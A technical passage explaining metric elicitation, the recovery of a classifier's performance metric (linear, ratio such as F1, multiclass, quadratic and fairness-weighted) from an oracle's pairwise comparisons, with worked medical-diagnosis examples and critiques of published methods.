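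The tolerance applies to the angle, and the same error in the angle can change the number of false alarms equated with a missed cancer by very different amounts. For the radiologist, an error of ±0.02 radians gives a range of 3.7 to 4.4 false alarms. For a doctor who equates a missed cancer with 40 false alarms, the same error gives a range of 22 to 200. Reducing the tolerance to 0.002 narrows her range to between 37 and 43 and takes a total of 40 comparisons. A learner who expects a lopsided trade-off should therefore set a tighter tolerance than the published experiments used.

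Hiranandani and colleagues ran the search on the synthetic population for eight simulated oracles, four with positive weights and four with negative weights, using a tolerance of 0.02. An oracle with negative weights prefers wrong predictions, so its preferred point lies on the lower edge and the search runs from 180° to 270°. No recovered weight differed from the true one by more than 0.01. These runs used exact rates and error-free answers, so they confirm the derivation but are weak evidence of how the search performs in practice. With rates estimated from real data, the search missed this tolerance much more often. Ali and colleagues later tried metric elicitation with people.

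### Ratio metrics

Many scores are linear in the confusion matrix. One is the utility in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier* (2026), which concerns classifiers that may answer with several classes when they are unsure. Other popular scores are ratios of two linear functions. The F1 score and the Jaccard coefficient both leave true negatives out of the count:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), Jaccard = TP/(TP + FP + FN).

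Hiranandani and colleagues call this family linear-fractional and write its members as

φ = (p₁₁TP + p₀₀TN + p₀)/(q₁₁TP + q₀₀TN + q₀).

Under a ratio metric, the relative weight of the two kinds of error changes with the classifier's score. For an oracle who judges by F1, one missed cancer is as bad as (2 − F1)/F1 false alarms, which is 3 when the classifier scores 0.5 and 1.5 when it scores 0.8.

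The binary search still finds her favourite. Points with the same score lie on a straight line, so the points that score at least s fill one side of a line. If two classifiers on the upper edge score at least s, so does every point on the segment between them. The edge bulges outwards, so each classifier on it between those two has higher TP and higher TN than some point on the segment, and therefore also scores at least s. The classifiers that score at least s thus form one unbroken stretch of the edge for every s, so the score has a single peak.

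However, the search reveals only the exchange rate at the peak. An F1 oracle and a linear oracle can rank the same classifier highest and still disagree about others. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore run a second search, along the lower edge, for the classifier that the oracle likes least. It uses the same algorithm with the answers reversed. At the tolerance of 0.05 that they chose for ratio metrics, each search takes five rounds, so the two together take 40 comparisons. The classifiers in the second search all raise the alarm for the patients who are least likely to have cancer, so no clinic would run an A/B test on them.

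The next step turns the two points into equations. Hiranandani and colleagues first restrict the family. They set p₀ to zero, take p₁₁ and p₀₀ to be non-negative with a sum of 1, and choose q₀ so that a perfect classifier scores 1. They also require p₁₁ ≥ q₁₁ and p₀₀ ≥ q₀₀, which ensures that the score never falls when TP or TN rises. Let τ be the oracle's highest achievable score. Sarkar and Deshpande (2023), in *Metric Elicitation*, a set of Stanford slides, write the line of points with this score as

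(p₁₁ − τq₁₁)TP + (p₀₀ − τq₀₀)TN = τq₀.

(The original paper misprints the second bracket.) This line touches the feasible set only at the favourite. Suppose the first search found the favourite at (TP*, TN*) with weights (u, v), and let c = uTP* + vTN*. Then uTP + vTN = c describes the same line, so the coefficients must agree up to some multiple α:

p₁₁ − τq₁₁ = αu, p₀₀ − τq₀₀ = αv, τq₀ = αc.

The classifier the user likes least gives a second system of equations. It has the same form as the first, but it has its own multiple and uses the lowest score in place of τ.

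Each system leaves one number free, which p₁₁ would determine. The algorithm tries every value of p₁₁ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each value, it solves the first system for a candidate formula φ′ and the second for another, φ″. It then computes φ′/φ″ at 2,000 points on the two edges and keeps the value of p₁₁ for which this ratio varies least. This grid search needs no further answers from the oracle. For F1 and its relatives, which differ only in how they weigh misses against false alarms, p₁₁ is known to be 1, so the first search is enough.

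### How well the search recovers ratio metrics

Under those restrictions, every ratio metric has the form N/(N + E), where N is a weighted sum of correct predictions and E is a weighted sum of errors. N is TP for both F1 and Jaccard, while E is (FP + FN)/2 for F1 and FP + FN for Jaccard. The ranking of classifiers depends only on N/E, so doubling all the error weights changes the scores but not the ranking. In *F*, a paper on making the F-measure easier to interpret, Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) derive the formula Jaccard = F1/(2 − F1) and point out that the two scores always lead to the same choice of classifier. In the example from the first section, A and B score 0.51 and 0.71 on F1, and 0.34 and 0.55 on Jaccard.

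A learner therefore cannot distinguish an F1 oracle from a Jaccard oracle with any number of comparisons. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) studies the same N/(N + E) family. Its scores have three free parameters, but only two affect the ranking, which is why *The Tile* (2024) can map the rankings onto a square. These two are the share of the weight on correct predictions that goes to true positives and the share of the weight on errors that goes to false negatives. The third, the overall weight of errors relative to correct predictions, does not affect the ranking, so comparisons cannot recover this scale either.

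Hiranandani and colleagues set a stricter target of recovering the true metric up to a constant multiple. They tested six metrics on the synthetic population and divided the recovered score by the true score at points along the upper edge. This ratio would be the same at every point if they had hit the target. The table gives the ratio's mean and standard deviation, next to the two shares that determine the ranking. The shares follow from the published coefficients.

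| True metric | True positives' share of the weight on correct predictions (true → recovered) | Misses' share of the weight on errors (true → recovered) | Recovered score ÷ true score, mean (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.00 (given) | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.92 (0.03) |
| F½ | 1.00 (given) | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.94 (0.02) |
| Third | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.90 (0.06) |
| Fourth | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.82 (0.05) |
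| Fifth | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 (0.01) |
| Sixth | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 1.02 (0.006) |

Their measure is a poor guide to whether the search worked. It rates the third and fourth metrics worst, with ratios that varied by 6 or 7% of their mean. The formula recovered for F1 is TP/(TP + ¾(FP + FN)), which lies between F1 and Jaccard. It ranks every pair of classifiers exactly as F1 does, so the elicitation succeeded even though the ratio to F1 is not constant. The sixth metric has the steadiest ratio, but its first share is 0.12 when it should be 0.20.

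The misses' share of the error weights is accurate to about 0.01 in every row. The other share is wrong whenever the grid search has to find it, and the estimate is always farther from 0.5 than the true value. This pattern suggests a flaw in the method, not just a loose tolerance. A likely cause is the matching step, because the algorithm solves both systems as if p₁₁ + p₀₀ were 1, although each has already been scaled by a different unknown factor. As a result, φ′ and φ″ can give errors different overall weights, and their ratio need not be constant even at the correct p₁₁. It would be better to choose the p₁₁ at which both systems give misses the same share of the error weights, since this compares rankings and needs no new answers. With rates estimated from a real dataset, the grid search did much worse, returning 0.16 instead of 0.60 for the fourth metric.

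None of this affects the choice of a threshold. In all six synthetic cases, the same classifier scored highest under the recovered metric and the true one, and the first search already finds that classifier. A clinic that wants only the best threshold for its current patients can therefore stop after 20 comparisons. It needs the second search to rank classifiers that are not optimal, or to use the metric on data where the best achievable score is different.

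## Searching a sphere of achievable rate vectors when there are many classes

With two classes, the best classifiers lie along a single curved edge, and the learner can search it from end to end. Suppose the clinic now wants to sort scans into three classes, aggressive cancer, slow-growing cancer and no cancer. The confusion matrix has nine entries, but each row adds up to the share of patients in that class. That leaves six free entries, one for each way of mistaking one class for another. With k classes there are k² − k such errors, so 12 for four classes and 90 for ten. A general linear metric has a weight for each type of error.

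### Flat parts of the boundary

The two-class search requires each ratio of weights to have its own optimal classifier. Hiranandani and colleagues point out in their multiclass paper that this condition can fail with more classes, because the boundary of the feasible set may have flat parts.

For example, a doctor who treats both kinds of cancer in the same way may not care whether a classifier confuses them, and may dislike a false alarm equally whichever cancer it names. She would then give the same score to every way of dividing the patients classified as having cancer between the two labels. The resulting confusion matrices fill a flat face of the feasible set, so there is no single favourite for a search to find.

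### A sphere inside the feasible set

Hiranandani and colleagues avoid the boundary of the feasible set by searching the surface of a sphere inside it. The sphere's centre, o, is the rate vector produced by guessing each class with equal probability. The method works for any list of error statistics. The example here uses one rate per class, as in the later work on quadratic metrics, so with three classes o is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

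Any point on a sphere of radius ρ around o can be written as o + ρu, where u has length one. If the oracle's weights a also have length one, her score for that point is

⟨a, o + ρu⟩ = ⟨a, o⟩ + ρ⟨a, u⟩.

The first term is the same for every point. The second is largest when u = a, because ⟨a, u⟩ is the cosine of the angle between a and u. Her favourite point on the sphere is therefore o + ρa, and a learner who finds it can subtract o and divide by ρ to get the weights.

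Suppose a specialist judges the three-class classifiers by 2 × (aggressive rate) + 1 × (slow-growing rate) + 2 × (healthy rate). The squares of her weights add up to 9, so dividing the weights by 3 gives the unit vector a = (0.667, 0.333, 0.667). With a sphere of radius ρ = 0.2, as in Hiranandani and colleagues' experiments on quadratic metrics, her favourite point is about (0.467, 0.400, 0.467).

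That classifier gets more than half of every class wrong. In this search, the specialist only compares classifiers not far from random guessing, whereas in the two-class search she compares the best ones available. This doesn't matter if the metric is exactly linear, because the trade-offs are then the same everywhere. But if she would trade rates differently at 45% than at 90%, the search recovers her preferences among classifiers too inaccurate for any clinic to use.

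The learner finds the radius from the data, without querying the oracle. For each rate, the published procedure computes the largest increase from o that some classifier can achieve while the other rates stay fixed, and marks the points at that distance from o in both directions along that rate's axis. It then takes the largest ball around o that fits inside the convex hull of all these points. Hiranandani and colleagues state that the radius is at least 1/k of the largest possible one. However, the procedure checks only increases, and a learner should check decreases as well. If the data separated three classes perfectly, each rate could rise by 0.667 from o but fall by only 0.333. The procedure would return a radius of 0.385, and some points on that sphere would have negative rates.

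With one rate per class, any signal in the data is enough for some ball to fit. A metric that weights every type of error separately needs richer data. The fairness paper by Hiranandani and colleagues assumes only that the classes have different probabilities given a patient's data. For example, if every patient had a one-in-three chance of slow-growing cancer whatever her scan showed, while the chances of the other two classes varied, a linear equation would relate the six error rates and no six-dimensional ball would fit.

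### Searching one angle at a time

The search routine is called linear performance metric elicitation, or LPME. It describes a list of q weights of length one by q − 1 angles, much as latitude and longitude describe a point on a globe. For three weights,

a₁ = cos θ₁, a₂ = sin θ₁ cos θ₂, a₃ = sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

The specialist's angles are θ₁ = 48.2° and θ₂ = 63.4°. The routine finds them as follows:

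1. Find the sign of each weight. The learner takes the favourite point for equal positive weights and compares it with the favourite point when one weight is negative. The specialist's first question is (0.449, 0.449, 0.449) against (0.218, 0.449, 0.449). These q easy questions narrow each angle to a quarter circle.
2. Pick a starting value for every angle, such as 45°.
3. Hold all the angles fixed except the first, and find its best value with the same binary search as in the two-class method.
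4. Keep that value and search the next angle, continuing to the last one.
5. Go through all the angles again for a fixed number of cycles, then convert the final angles into weights.

The original multiclass version assumes that the signs are known and skips the first step.

When only one angle varies, the points trace an arc of a circle, and the score along it is a constant plus a multiple of cos(θ − θ*), where θ* is the best angle. The score has a single peak, so the binary search works. In the first round, the specialist prefers the point at θ₁ = 45°, (0.475, 0.433, 0.433), to its neighbours (0.518, 0.387, 0.387) and (0.410, 0.464, 0.464), so the learner keeps the middle half of the range, from 22.5° to 67.5°. The next table gives the result of each complete search, ignoring the small error from the tolerance.

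| After searching | θ₁ | θ₂ | Current favourite point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45° | 45° | (0.475, 0.433, 0.433) |
| θ₁, first cycle | 46.7° | 45° | (0.471, 0.436, 0.436) |
| θ₂, first cycle | 46.7° | 63.4° | (0.471, 0.398, 0.463) |
| θ₁, second cycle | 48.2° | 63.4° | (0.467, 0.400, 0.467) |

The first search for θ₁ is slightly off because θ₂ is still wrong, but the first search for θ₂ finds the right value even though θ₁ is off. In general, the best value of each angle depends only on the angles that come after it. A learner who started with the last angle and worked backwards would therefore need only one cycle, as long as the answers were correct. The published versions all need several cycles because they start with the first angle.

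### Counting the questions

Each search halves a quarter circle until the interval is no wider than the tolerance ε, which takes log₂(π/2ε) halvings, rounded up. The fairness paper uses four cycles and four comparisons per halving, for a total of

16(q − 1) log₂(π/2ε)

comparisons after the opening questions. For the specialist, with q = 3 and ε = 0.01, there are eight halvings per search and 16 × 2 × 8 = 256 comparisons. The paper on quadratic metrics cuts this to three cycles and at most three comparisons per halving. The original paper reports that two cycles were enough at this tolerance.

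If the answers are correct, the distance between the true and estimated weights is at most of order √q ε. The square root arises because each angle is off by at most about ε/2, and errors in different angles move the weights in perpendicular directions, so they combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. For the specialist, the distance is at most about 0.007. Hiranandani and colleagues report that in the original simulations with three and four classes (6 and 12 weights), every recovered weight was within 0.01 of the true one.

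Most of the 256 comparisons are unnecessary, because a linear metric needs only one well-chosen comparison per halving, as in the two-class search. The score along an arc is symmetric about its peak, so the learner can compare two points at equal distances on either side of the interval's midpoint. The peak is on the same side as the point the oracle prefers. If the search works backwards from the last angle, the specialist would answer 16 questions after the opening ones.

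These questions would also be easier to read. In the last round of the published search, neighbouring classifiers differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point in every rate. The two points in the symmetric version can be far apart. To test whether θ₂ is above or below 63.4°, the learner could hold the aggressive rate at 33.3% and ask the specialist to choose between these two classifiers:

| | Slow-growing rate | Healthy rate |
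|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 52.3% | 39.7% |
| Second classifier | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The first gains 25.3 points on slow-growing cancers and loses 12.6 on healthy patients. She considers them tied because one point of the healthy rate is worth two points of the slow-growing rate to her, but she can at least see what she is being asked to compare.

### Metrics that count only correct predictions

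When a metric weights only correct predictions, with one weight per class, Hiranandani and colleagues offer a simpler method that needs no sphere and finds the weights two at a time. They assume, much as in the two-class case, that the ratio of any two class probabilities varies smoothly over the patients, with no gaps and no large group sharing the same value. Under this assumption, the set of achievable correct predictions has no flat parts.

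The method takes class 1 as a reference and pairs it with each other class in turn. For class i, it considers only classifiers that always predict either 1 or i. These never label any other class correctly, so the other weights drop out of the comparison, and the problem has the same shape as the two-class one. If the weights are m on class 1 and 1 − m on class i, the best such classifier predicts class 1 whenever

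m η₁(x) ≥ (1 − m) ηᵢ(x),

where η₁(x) and ηᵢ(x) are the patient's probabilities of belonging to the two classes. A binary search over m between 0 and 1 finds the oracle's favourite, and the ratio of her weights is aᵢ/a₁ = (1 − m)/m. After k − 1 searches the learner has every ratio and scales the weights to sum to 1.

If the three classes are equally common, the specialist's weights on patients are in the same ratio as her weights on rates. The first search compares slow-growing with aggressive cancer and ends at m = 2/3, which gives a weight ratio of 1/2. The second compares no cancer with aggressive cancer and ends at m = 1/2, which gives a ratio of 1. The weights are therefore 0.4 for aggressive cancer, 0.2 for slow-growing cancer and 0.4 for no cancer.

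This needs 4(k − 1) log₂(1/ε) comparisons, with the logarithm rounded up. The difference from LPME grows quickly with the number of classes, as these counts for a tolerance of 0.01 show. The rows for three and four classes match the simulations, except in the four-cycle column.

| Classes | Types of error | Pairwise ratios | LPME, two cycles | LPME, four cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 56 | 320 | 640 |
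| 4 | 12 | 84 | 704 | 1,408 |
| 10 | 90 | 252 | 5,696 | 11,392 |

A user can't be expected to answer 5,696 questions. Hiranandani recommends a restricted metric when there are many classes, though with ten classes even the simpler method's 252 comparisons are a lot for one person. The drawback is that such a metric treats mislabelling an aggressive cancer as equally bad whether the label is "slow-growing" or "healthy".

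The questions are also strange. In the first search, the specialist has to choose between two classifiers that diagnose every patient with cancer, including the healthy ones. Such classifiers exist, so the queries are formally feasible, but a clinic could hardly run an A/B test on them.

The choice of reference class also affects accuracy. If class 1 has a tenth of the weight of class i, the true m is 0.091, and an error of 0.005 in m changes the ratio from 10 to 9.4 or 10.6, depending on the error's direction. With equal weights, the same error changes the ratio by only 2%. It is therefore better to choose a reference class that the oracle weights heavily.

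Like the two-class search, this method extends to ratio metrics, but it then needs twice as many comparisons. If the metric has no known formula but always increases with each kind of correct prediction, the same search gives a linear approximation to it near the best classifier.

### Adding price and speed

Bhateja and colleagues extend this pairwise search to weigh accuracy against price or speed. To build the questions, the learner needs to know which classifier is best when the weights are m on accuracy and 1 − m on, say, price. With two classes, the learner can find this classifier from the probabilities, but for accuracy and price it needs the frontier, the curve that gives the lowest price at each level of accuracy. The best classifier is at the point where the slope of the frontier matches the ratio of the weights.

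On the quarter-ellipse frontier of the simulations, this point has a simple formula. If θ is its angle on the ellipse, A is the range of the attribute and ζ₁ is the share of cases in class 1, then

tan θ = ζ₁m / (A(1 − m)).

Bhateja and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.001, so each search takes ten halvings with four comparisons each, or 40 queries. This accounts for the 120 and 200 queries in their simulations.

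Real frontiers are harder to obtain. A hospital choosing among a dozen products has only a dozen points, not a continuous curve, and Bhateja and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated version would not apply if the learner could ask only about existing classifiers. For an unknown frontier, they suggest a bisection search, provided that more of one attribute always means less of the other. The method also requires the value of each attribute to be linear. They note that this fails for the length of a chatbot's answer, because extra words help up to a point and then make the answer worse.

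### Other ways to learn linear preferences

The search for linear weights works for any option described by d numbers, not only for classifiers. Other researchers study this general problem, and some of their methods need far fewer questions than LPME.

Linearity matters here because, without it, the number of comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues prove this for finding the outcome with the highest total score for two people, assuming only that improving any objective never makes an outcome worse for either of them.

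Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show why the learner should also choose the questions. If one option in every pair is better on all attributes, anyone with positive weights gives the same answers, so even unlimited error-free answers reveal nothing about the weights. Randomly drawn pairs are enough for the easier task of predicting answers to similar pairs.

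When the learner can choose the pairs, Ge and colleagues use a binary search on one axis at a time. Three positive weights that sum to 1 form a triangle, and d such weights form a similar shape with d − 1 dimensions. Comparing x with y cuts this shape along the weights for which the two options tie. The algorithm picks x and y so that the cut passes through the middle of the remaining region along the current axis, then keeps the side that fits the answer. It moves to the next axis once the region is narrow enough. Each answer removes at least two-fifths of the width, so the total number of comparisons is of order d log(√d/ε).

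Cutting-plane methods also shrink the region of possible weights, but they don't go axis by axis. Zilberstein and colleagues' version computes a central point of the region, well away from all the cuts so far. It then constructs two options that would tie under those central weights and differ in the direction where the weights are still most uncertain. This works well in practice, although the method can stall at high accuracy. The number of questions also has no limit known in advance, so the learner can only measure the remaining region afterwards and stop once it is small enough.

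Iterative sieving, from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025), starts with a finite list of options and looks for the best one. Zilberstein and colleagues apply it to a dense grid of points on the part of the unit sphere where all coordinates are non-negative. The best point on that sphere is the list of weights itself, by the same argument as for LPME with o = 0 and ρ = 1. The algorithm proceeds in rounds:

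1. Draw a random sample of the remaining points and have the person sort it by pairwise comparisons.
2. Remove every point that the sorted order proves to be no better than the top of the sample.
3. Repeat until only a few points remain, then compare those directly.

The second step requires no questions. If the person ranks x₁ above x₂ and x₂ above x₃, she must also prefer x₁ to any x for which x₁ − x is a sum of positive multiples of x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃. With a large enough sample, each round removes at least half the points on average. The required sample size depends on the conic dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of points in which earlier comparisons never determine the next one. For the grid, this dimension is of order d log(1/ε). Sorting that many points in each of about d log(1/ε) rounds gives the total in the table below.

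Zilberstein and colleagues combine the two methods. Their algorithm asks at most T cutting-plane questions (T = 30 in their study), then starts sieving. It also removes any point that cannot beat the current favourite under any weights that still fit the answers. The combined method keeps the guarantee of sieving and does most of its work in the faster cutting-plane phase.

| Method | Order of the number of comparisons for d weights | Options in the published queries |
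|---|---|---|
| LPME | d log(1/ε) for a fixed number of cycles | Achievable |
| Pairwise ratios | d log(1/ε), correct predictions only | Achievable |
| Binary search by Ge and colleagues | d log(√d/ε) | Any pair the learner can construct |
| Cutting planes | No bound in advance | Hypothetical |
| Iterative sieving | d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), on average | Hypothetical, or any finite list |
| Two-phase method | The sieving bound plus T | Hypothetical |
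| Lower bound for any method | d log(1/ε) | |

The lower bound comes from the same kind of counting as in the two-class case, with about (1/ε)^(d−1) lists of weights to tell apart and three possible answers to each question, including a tie. The bound for the method of Ge and colleagues is within a small factor of this, while the bound for sieving is larger by roughly another factor of d log(1/ε). The tolerance in the first two rows applies to each search separately, so an overall error of ε requires a slightly tighter tolerance. LPME then has about the same bound as the method of Ge and colleagues, but with a larger constant.

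Simulations with six weights show how much the constants matter. Zilberstein and colleagues ran each method on 20 random lists of weights, with a limit of 250 questions. Random questions never reached the target. Sieving needed more than 100 questions as the tolerance tightened, and cutting planes needed up to about 50. The two-phase method needed fewer than either. It needed about as many as the binary search of Ge and colleagues, and performed better than that search when answers were noisy. LPME was not in the comparison, but with six weights and a tolerance of 0.05 its formula gives 200 comparisons for two cycles and 400 for four. The symmetric version that starts with the last angle would need 25.

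LPME and the pairwise-ratio methods are the only ones designed to keep to achievable options, but the other methods in the table that choose their own pairs can do so too once the learner has found the sphere. Achievability is therefore not a reason to prefer LPME or the pairwise-ratio methods. A linear oracle's answer depends only on the direction of the difference between two options. When a method calls for comparing x with y, the learner can ask about o + t(x − y) and o − t(x − y) instead, with t small enough for both points to fit inside the sphere. The answer is the same, and both rate vectors belong to real classifiers. If the sphere is small, the differences between the two classifiers are also small, which is a problem for human judges but not for simulated ones.

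## Recovering quadratic and fairness metrics from several directions

LPME assumes that the oracle's trade-offs are the same everywhere. Suppose the clinic's director thinks instead that each kind of error matters more as it becomes more common. She scores a two-class classifier by

φ(r) = −½[2(1 − r₁)² + (1 − r₂)²],

where r₁ is the cancer rate and r₂ the healthy rate. Classifier A misses 5% of cancers and raises false alarms for 20% of healthy patients. Starting from A, one point of the healthy rate is worth two points of the cancer rate to her. Classifier B has the opposite error rates, and starting from B, one point of the cancer rate is worth eight points of the healthy rate. No single pair of weights describes both trade-offs.

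A learner can still run LPME in a small region, where the metric is nearly linear, and then repeat it in other regions to see how the trade-off changes. But each run returns only a direction, so if the ratio of the second weight to the first is 0.5 in one region and 0.625 in another, the learner cannot tell whether the first weight fell or the second rose.

### Quadratic metrics

Hiranandani and colleagues solve this problem for quadratic metrics, which have the form

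φ(r) = Σ aᵢrᵢ + ½ Σ Bᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ.

The list a holds the linear weights. The symmetric matrix B describes how the value of improving one rate changes as that rate or another rises. The definition requires B to be negative semidefinite, which means that returns never increase as a classifier keeps improving in the same direction. As with linear metrics, the scale is a convention, and here the squares of all entries of a and B sum to 1. Before scaling, the director's metric has a = (2, 1), B₁₁ = −2, B₂₂ = −1 and B₁₂ = 0.

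Some standard metrics are quadratic. The Q-mean, which engineers use when some classes are rare, averages the squared error rates of the classes. The director's metric is a weighted version of it. Another quadratic metric penalises a classifier when the share of cases it assigns to a class differs from a target share.

Near a point z, a small rise in rate i changes the score at the rate aᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼzⱼ. These slopes act as the weights of a linear metric inside a small ball around z, so LPME can find their ratios there. The full procedure has three parts:

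1. Run LPME in a small ball around o, the rate vector of random guessing.
2. Run it around k further points z₁, …, zₖ, where zⱼ lies a fixed distance from o along the axis of rate j.
3. Run it once more around the mirror image of z₁ on the other side of o, which the paper writes as −z₁.

All the balls must fit inside the achievable sphere from the previous section, so every query still corresponds to real classifiers.

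With two classes there are five unknowns: a₁, a₂, B₁₁, B₁₂ and B₂₂. The procedure makes four runs, each of which gives one ratio, and the scaling convention supplies the fifth equation. If the centres are 0.1 from o, the director's answers lead to these ratios:

| Centre of the ball | Her slopes (cancer, healthy) | Ratio that LPME returns (healthy ÷ cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| o = (0.5, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.500 |
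| z₁ = (0.6, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.625 |
| z₂ = (0.5, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.400 |
| −z₁, which is (0.4, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.5) | 0.417 |

The learner observes only the last column. The ratio rises from 0.5 at o to 0.625 at z₁, which could mean that the cancer slope fell by a fifth, that the healthy slope rose by a quarter, or some mixture of the two. The extra run, at the mirror image of z₁, distinguishes these cases because in a quadratic metric a step in the opposite direction changes each slope by the same amount with the opposite sign. The ratio there would be 0.375/1 = 0.375 if only the healthy slope had changed, and 0.5/1.2 ≈ 0.417 if only the cancer slope had. LPME returns 0.417, so only the cancer slope changed.

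To solve the equations, the learner provisionally sets the cancer slope at o to 1, so the healthy slope there is 0.5. Let x and y be the changes in the two slopes between o and z₁. Then

0.5 + y = 0.625(1 + x), 0.5 − y = 0.417(1 − x).

Adding the two equations gives x = −0.2, and then y = 0. Dividing by the distance of 0.1 gives B₁₁ = −2 and B₁₂ = 0. Since B is symmetric, B₂₁ is also 0, so the cancer slope is the same at z₂ as at o. The ratio of 0.4 therefore means the healthy slope has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, which gives B₂₂ = −1. Subtracting the effect of B from the slopes at o leaves a = (2, 1), and dividing a and B by √10 makes the squares of their entries sum to 1.

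Solving these equations directly is safer than using the closed formula printed in the paper, which omits the distance between the centres and, in its last term, one of the ratios. In this example, the formula would give −0.2 instead of −2 for B₁₁ and −0.13 instead of −1 for B₂₂.

### Small changes in direction

The solution depends on small differences between ratios, so small errors in the angles can change it a lot. If each of the three angles that determine B₁₁ is off by 0.005 radians, half the tolerance of the published simulations, the estimate of B₁₁ could be anywhere from about −0.8 to −3.2, when the true value is −2. If the centres were 0.19 from o, the range would narrow to between −1.7 and −2.3. But in a sphere of radius 0.2, that leaves room only for balls of radius 0.01, in which all the classifiers are nearly the same.

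The published method also needs small balls because the metric curves within each ball, which makes LPME's linear approximation slightly wrong. The symmetric questions at the end of the previous section avoid this error. For any quadratic metric, the quadratic terms cancel in the difference φ(z + v) − φ(z − v), leaving exactly twice the sum of the entries of v weighted by the slopes at z. A learner who asks only about pairs symmetric about the centre can therefore use the largest ball that fits.

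The procedure also fails completely when the oracle's metric is linear, even though linear metrics belong to the quadratic family. The formula for x divides by the difference between the ratios at z₁ and at its mirror image. For a linear metric these ratios are equal, so the formula becomes 0/0. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the slopes at each centre are not all zero, but this doesn't exclude the linear case.

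If the ratios are the same at every centre and the metric's slopes do not reverse, the metric ranks classifiers within the sphere exactly as a linear metric does, even if it is not linear itself. An example is a weighted sum u of the rates minus a small multiple of u². This metric increases with u over the relevant range, so by the argument about ordinal equivalence no comparison can reveal the curvature. The learner should then report a linear metric. If the ratios match only at z₁ and its mirror image, an extra run along another axis can supply the missing equation.

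### The number of questions and the errors

With k classes, the metric has k + k(k + 1)/2 unknowns, and the method runs LPME k + 2 times. Each run takes on the order of k log(1/ε) comparisons, so the total is on the order of k² log(1/ε). Hiranandani and colleagues prove, by the same kind of counting as for linear metrics, that any method needs at least on the order of k² log(1/(k√k ε)) comparisons to recover the weights to within k√k ε. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the number of unknowns at about the best possible rate, though the constant is large.

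The next table gives the average number of questions over 100 randomly generated metrics at a tolerance of 0.01. The last column gives the number of questions the symmetric version would need with one comparison per halving and a single pass through the angles, including the questions used to find the signs.

| Classes | Unknown weights | LPME runs | Published method | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
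| 2 | 5 | 4 | 265 | 40 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 669 | 95 |
| 4 | 14 | 6 | 1,206 | 168 |
| 5 | 20 | 7 | 1,880 | 259 |

In these simulations the oracle made no errors, and the queries came from a sphere of radius 0.2. Judging by the plot scales in the published version, the distance between the true and recovered weights reached about 0.025 for a and about 0.25 for B. The vector of all the weights has length one, so an error of 0.25 is substantial. Guessing that all the weights are equal gave errors roughly ten times as large as the method's.

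The errors varied most with five classes. Hiranandani and colleagues trace this to a few metrics with a slope close to zero, because the solution divides by such slopes and multiplies several of the resulting fractions. They tested this explanation on two sets of 100 metrics, one restricted to metrics with at least one slope above 0.01 and the other unrestricted. The errors were much higher in the unrestricted set. A learner can reduce the problem by choosing a rate with a large slope as the reference, since the method doesn't require the reference to be the first rate.

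An imperfect estimate of the metric may still be good enough to choose a classifier. If the true and recovered scores never differ by more than η, the classifier that scores highest under the recovered metric is at most 2η worse than the best classifier under the true metric. This is because its recovered score is at least as high as the best classifier's, and each of their true scores is within η of the recovered one.

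The same idea extends to polynomials of higher degree. A cubic metric is nearly quadratic in a small region, so the learner can run the quadratic procedure around several centres and combine the results. This takes on the order of k³ questions, up to a logarithmic factor, and each further degree multiplies the count by k. The extension is attractive in theory because polynomials can approximate any continuous metric. But each level uses smaller balls inside the previous ones and more ratios of estimated quantities, so the errors described above would compound. The published simulations do not go beyond quadratic metrics.

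For problems with many classes, Hiranandani and colleagues advise simplifying the metric before asking any questions. With 1,000 classes, B alone has about half a million distinct entries. Grouping similar classes into clusters that share weights reduces the number of unknowns to roughly the square of the number of clusters. If B has entries only on its diagonal, as in the director's case, the number of questions grows with k rather than k².

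### Putting a price on unequal treatment

Concern about fairness can also make a metric nonlinear. Suppose the director learns that the clinic's classifier misses more cancers among patients under 50 than among older patients. She wants few errors overall and similar error rates in the two age groups. Researchers have proposed many measures of such gaps, and common ones can contradict each other. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 to elicit the weights on errors, the weights on gaps and the balance between them. Earlier work had assumed that both sets of weights were known and elicited only the balance, by asking people for ratios.

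Their metric is a cost, so lower is better, and its rates are error rates. With two classes, each group g has a rate vector rᵍ made up of its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. For two groups, the metric is

Ψ = (1 − λ)⟨a, r⟩ + λ⟨b, |r¹ − r²|⟩,

where r holds the error rates of all patients together and |r¹ − r²| the absolute gaps between the groups. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the trade-off parameter. The weights in a and b are not negative, and each list has length one. With more groups, every pair has its own list of gap weights, and the lengths of these lists sum to 1. Equal opportunity, a well-known fairness criterion, corresponds to putting weight only on the gap in one class, such as the gap in miss rates. Equalised odds puts weight on the gaps in both classes.

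Suppose the director has a = (0.8, 0.6), b = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.2, where the first entry of each vector is the weight for misses. Suppose also that half the cancer patients and half the healthy patients are under 50. Then (1 − λ)a = (0.64, 0.48) and λb = (0.12, 0.16), so she would accept a rise in the overall miss rate from 15% to nearly 17% to close a ten-point gap in miss rates between the age groups.

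The absolute value makes the metric nonlinear, because the slope depends on which group has the higher error rate. The elicitation therefore uses only regions where the metric is linear. It also assumes that the clinic can use a different classifier for each group and so set each group's rates independently. The rates are drawn from a sphere that is achievable for every group.

### The three stages

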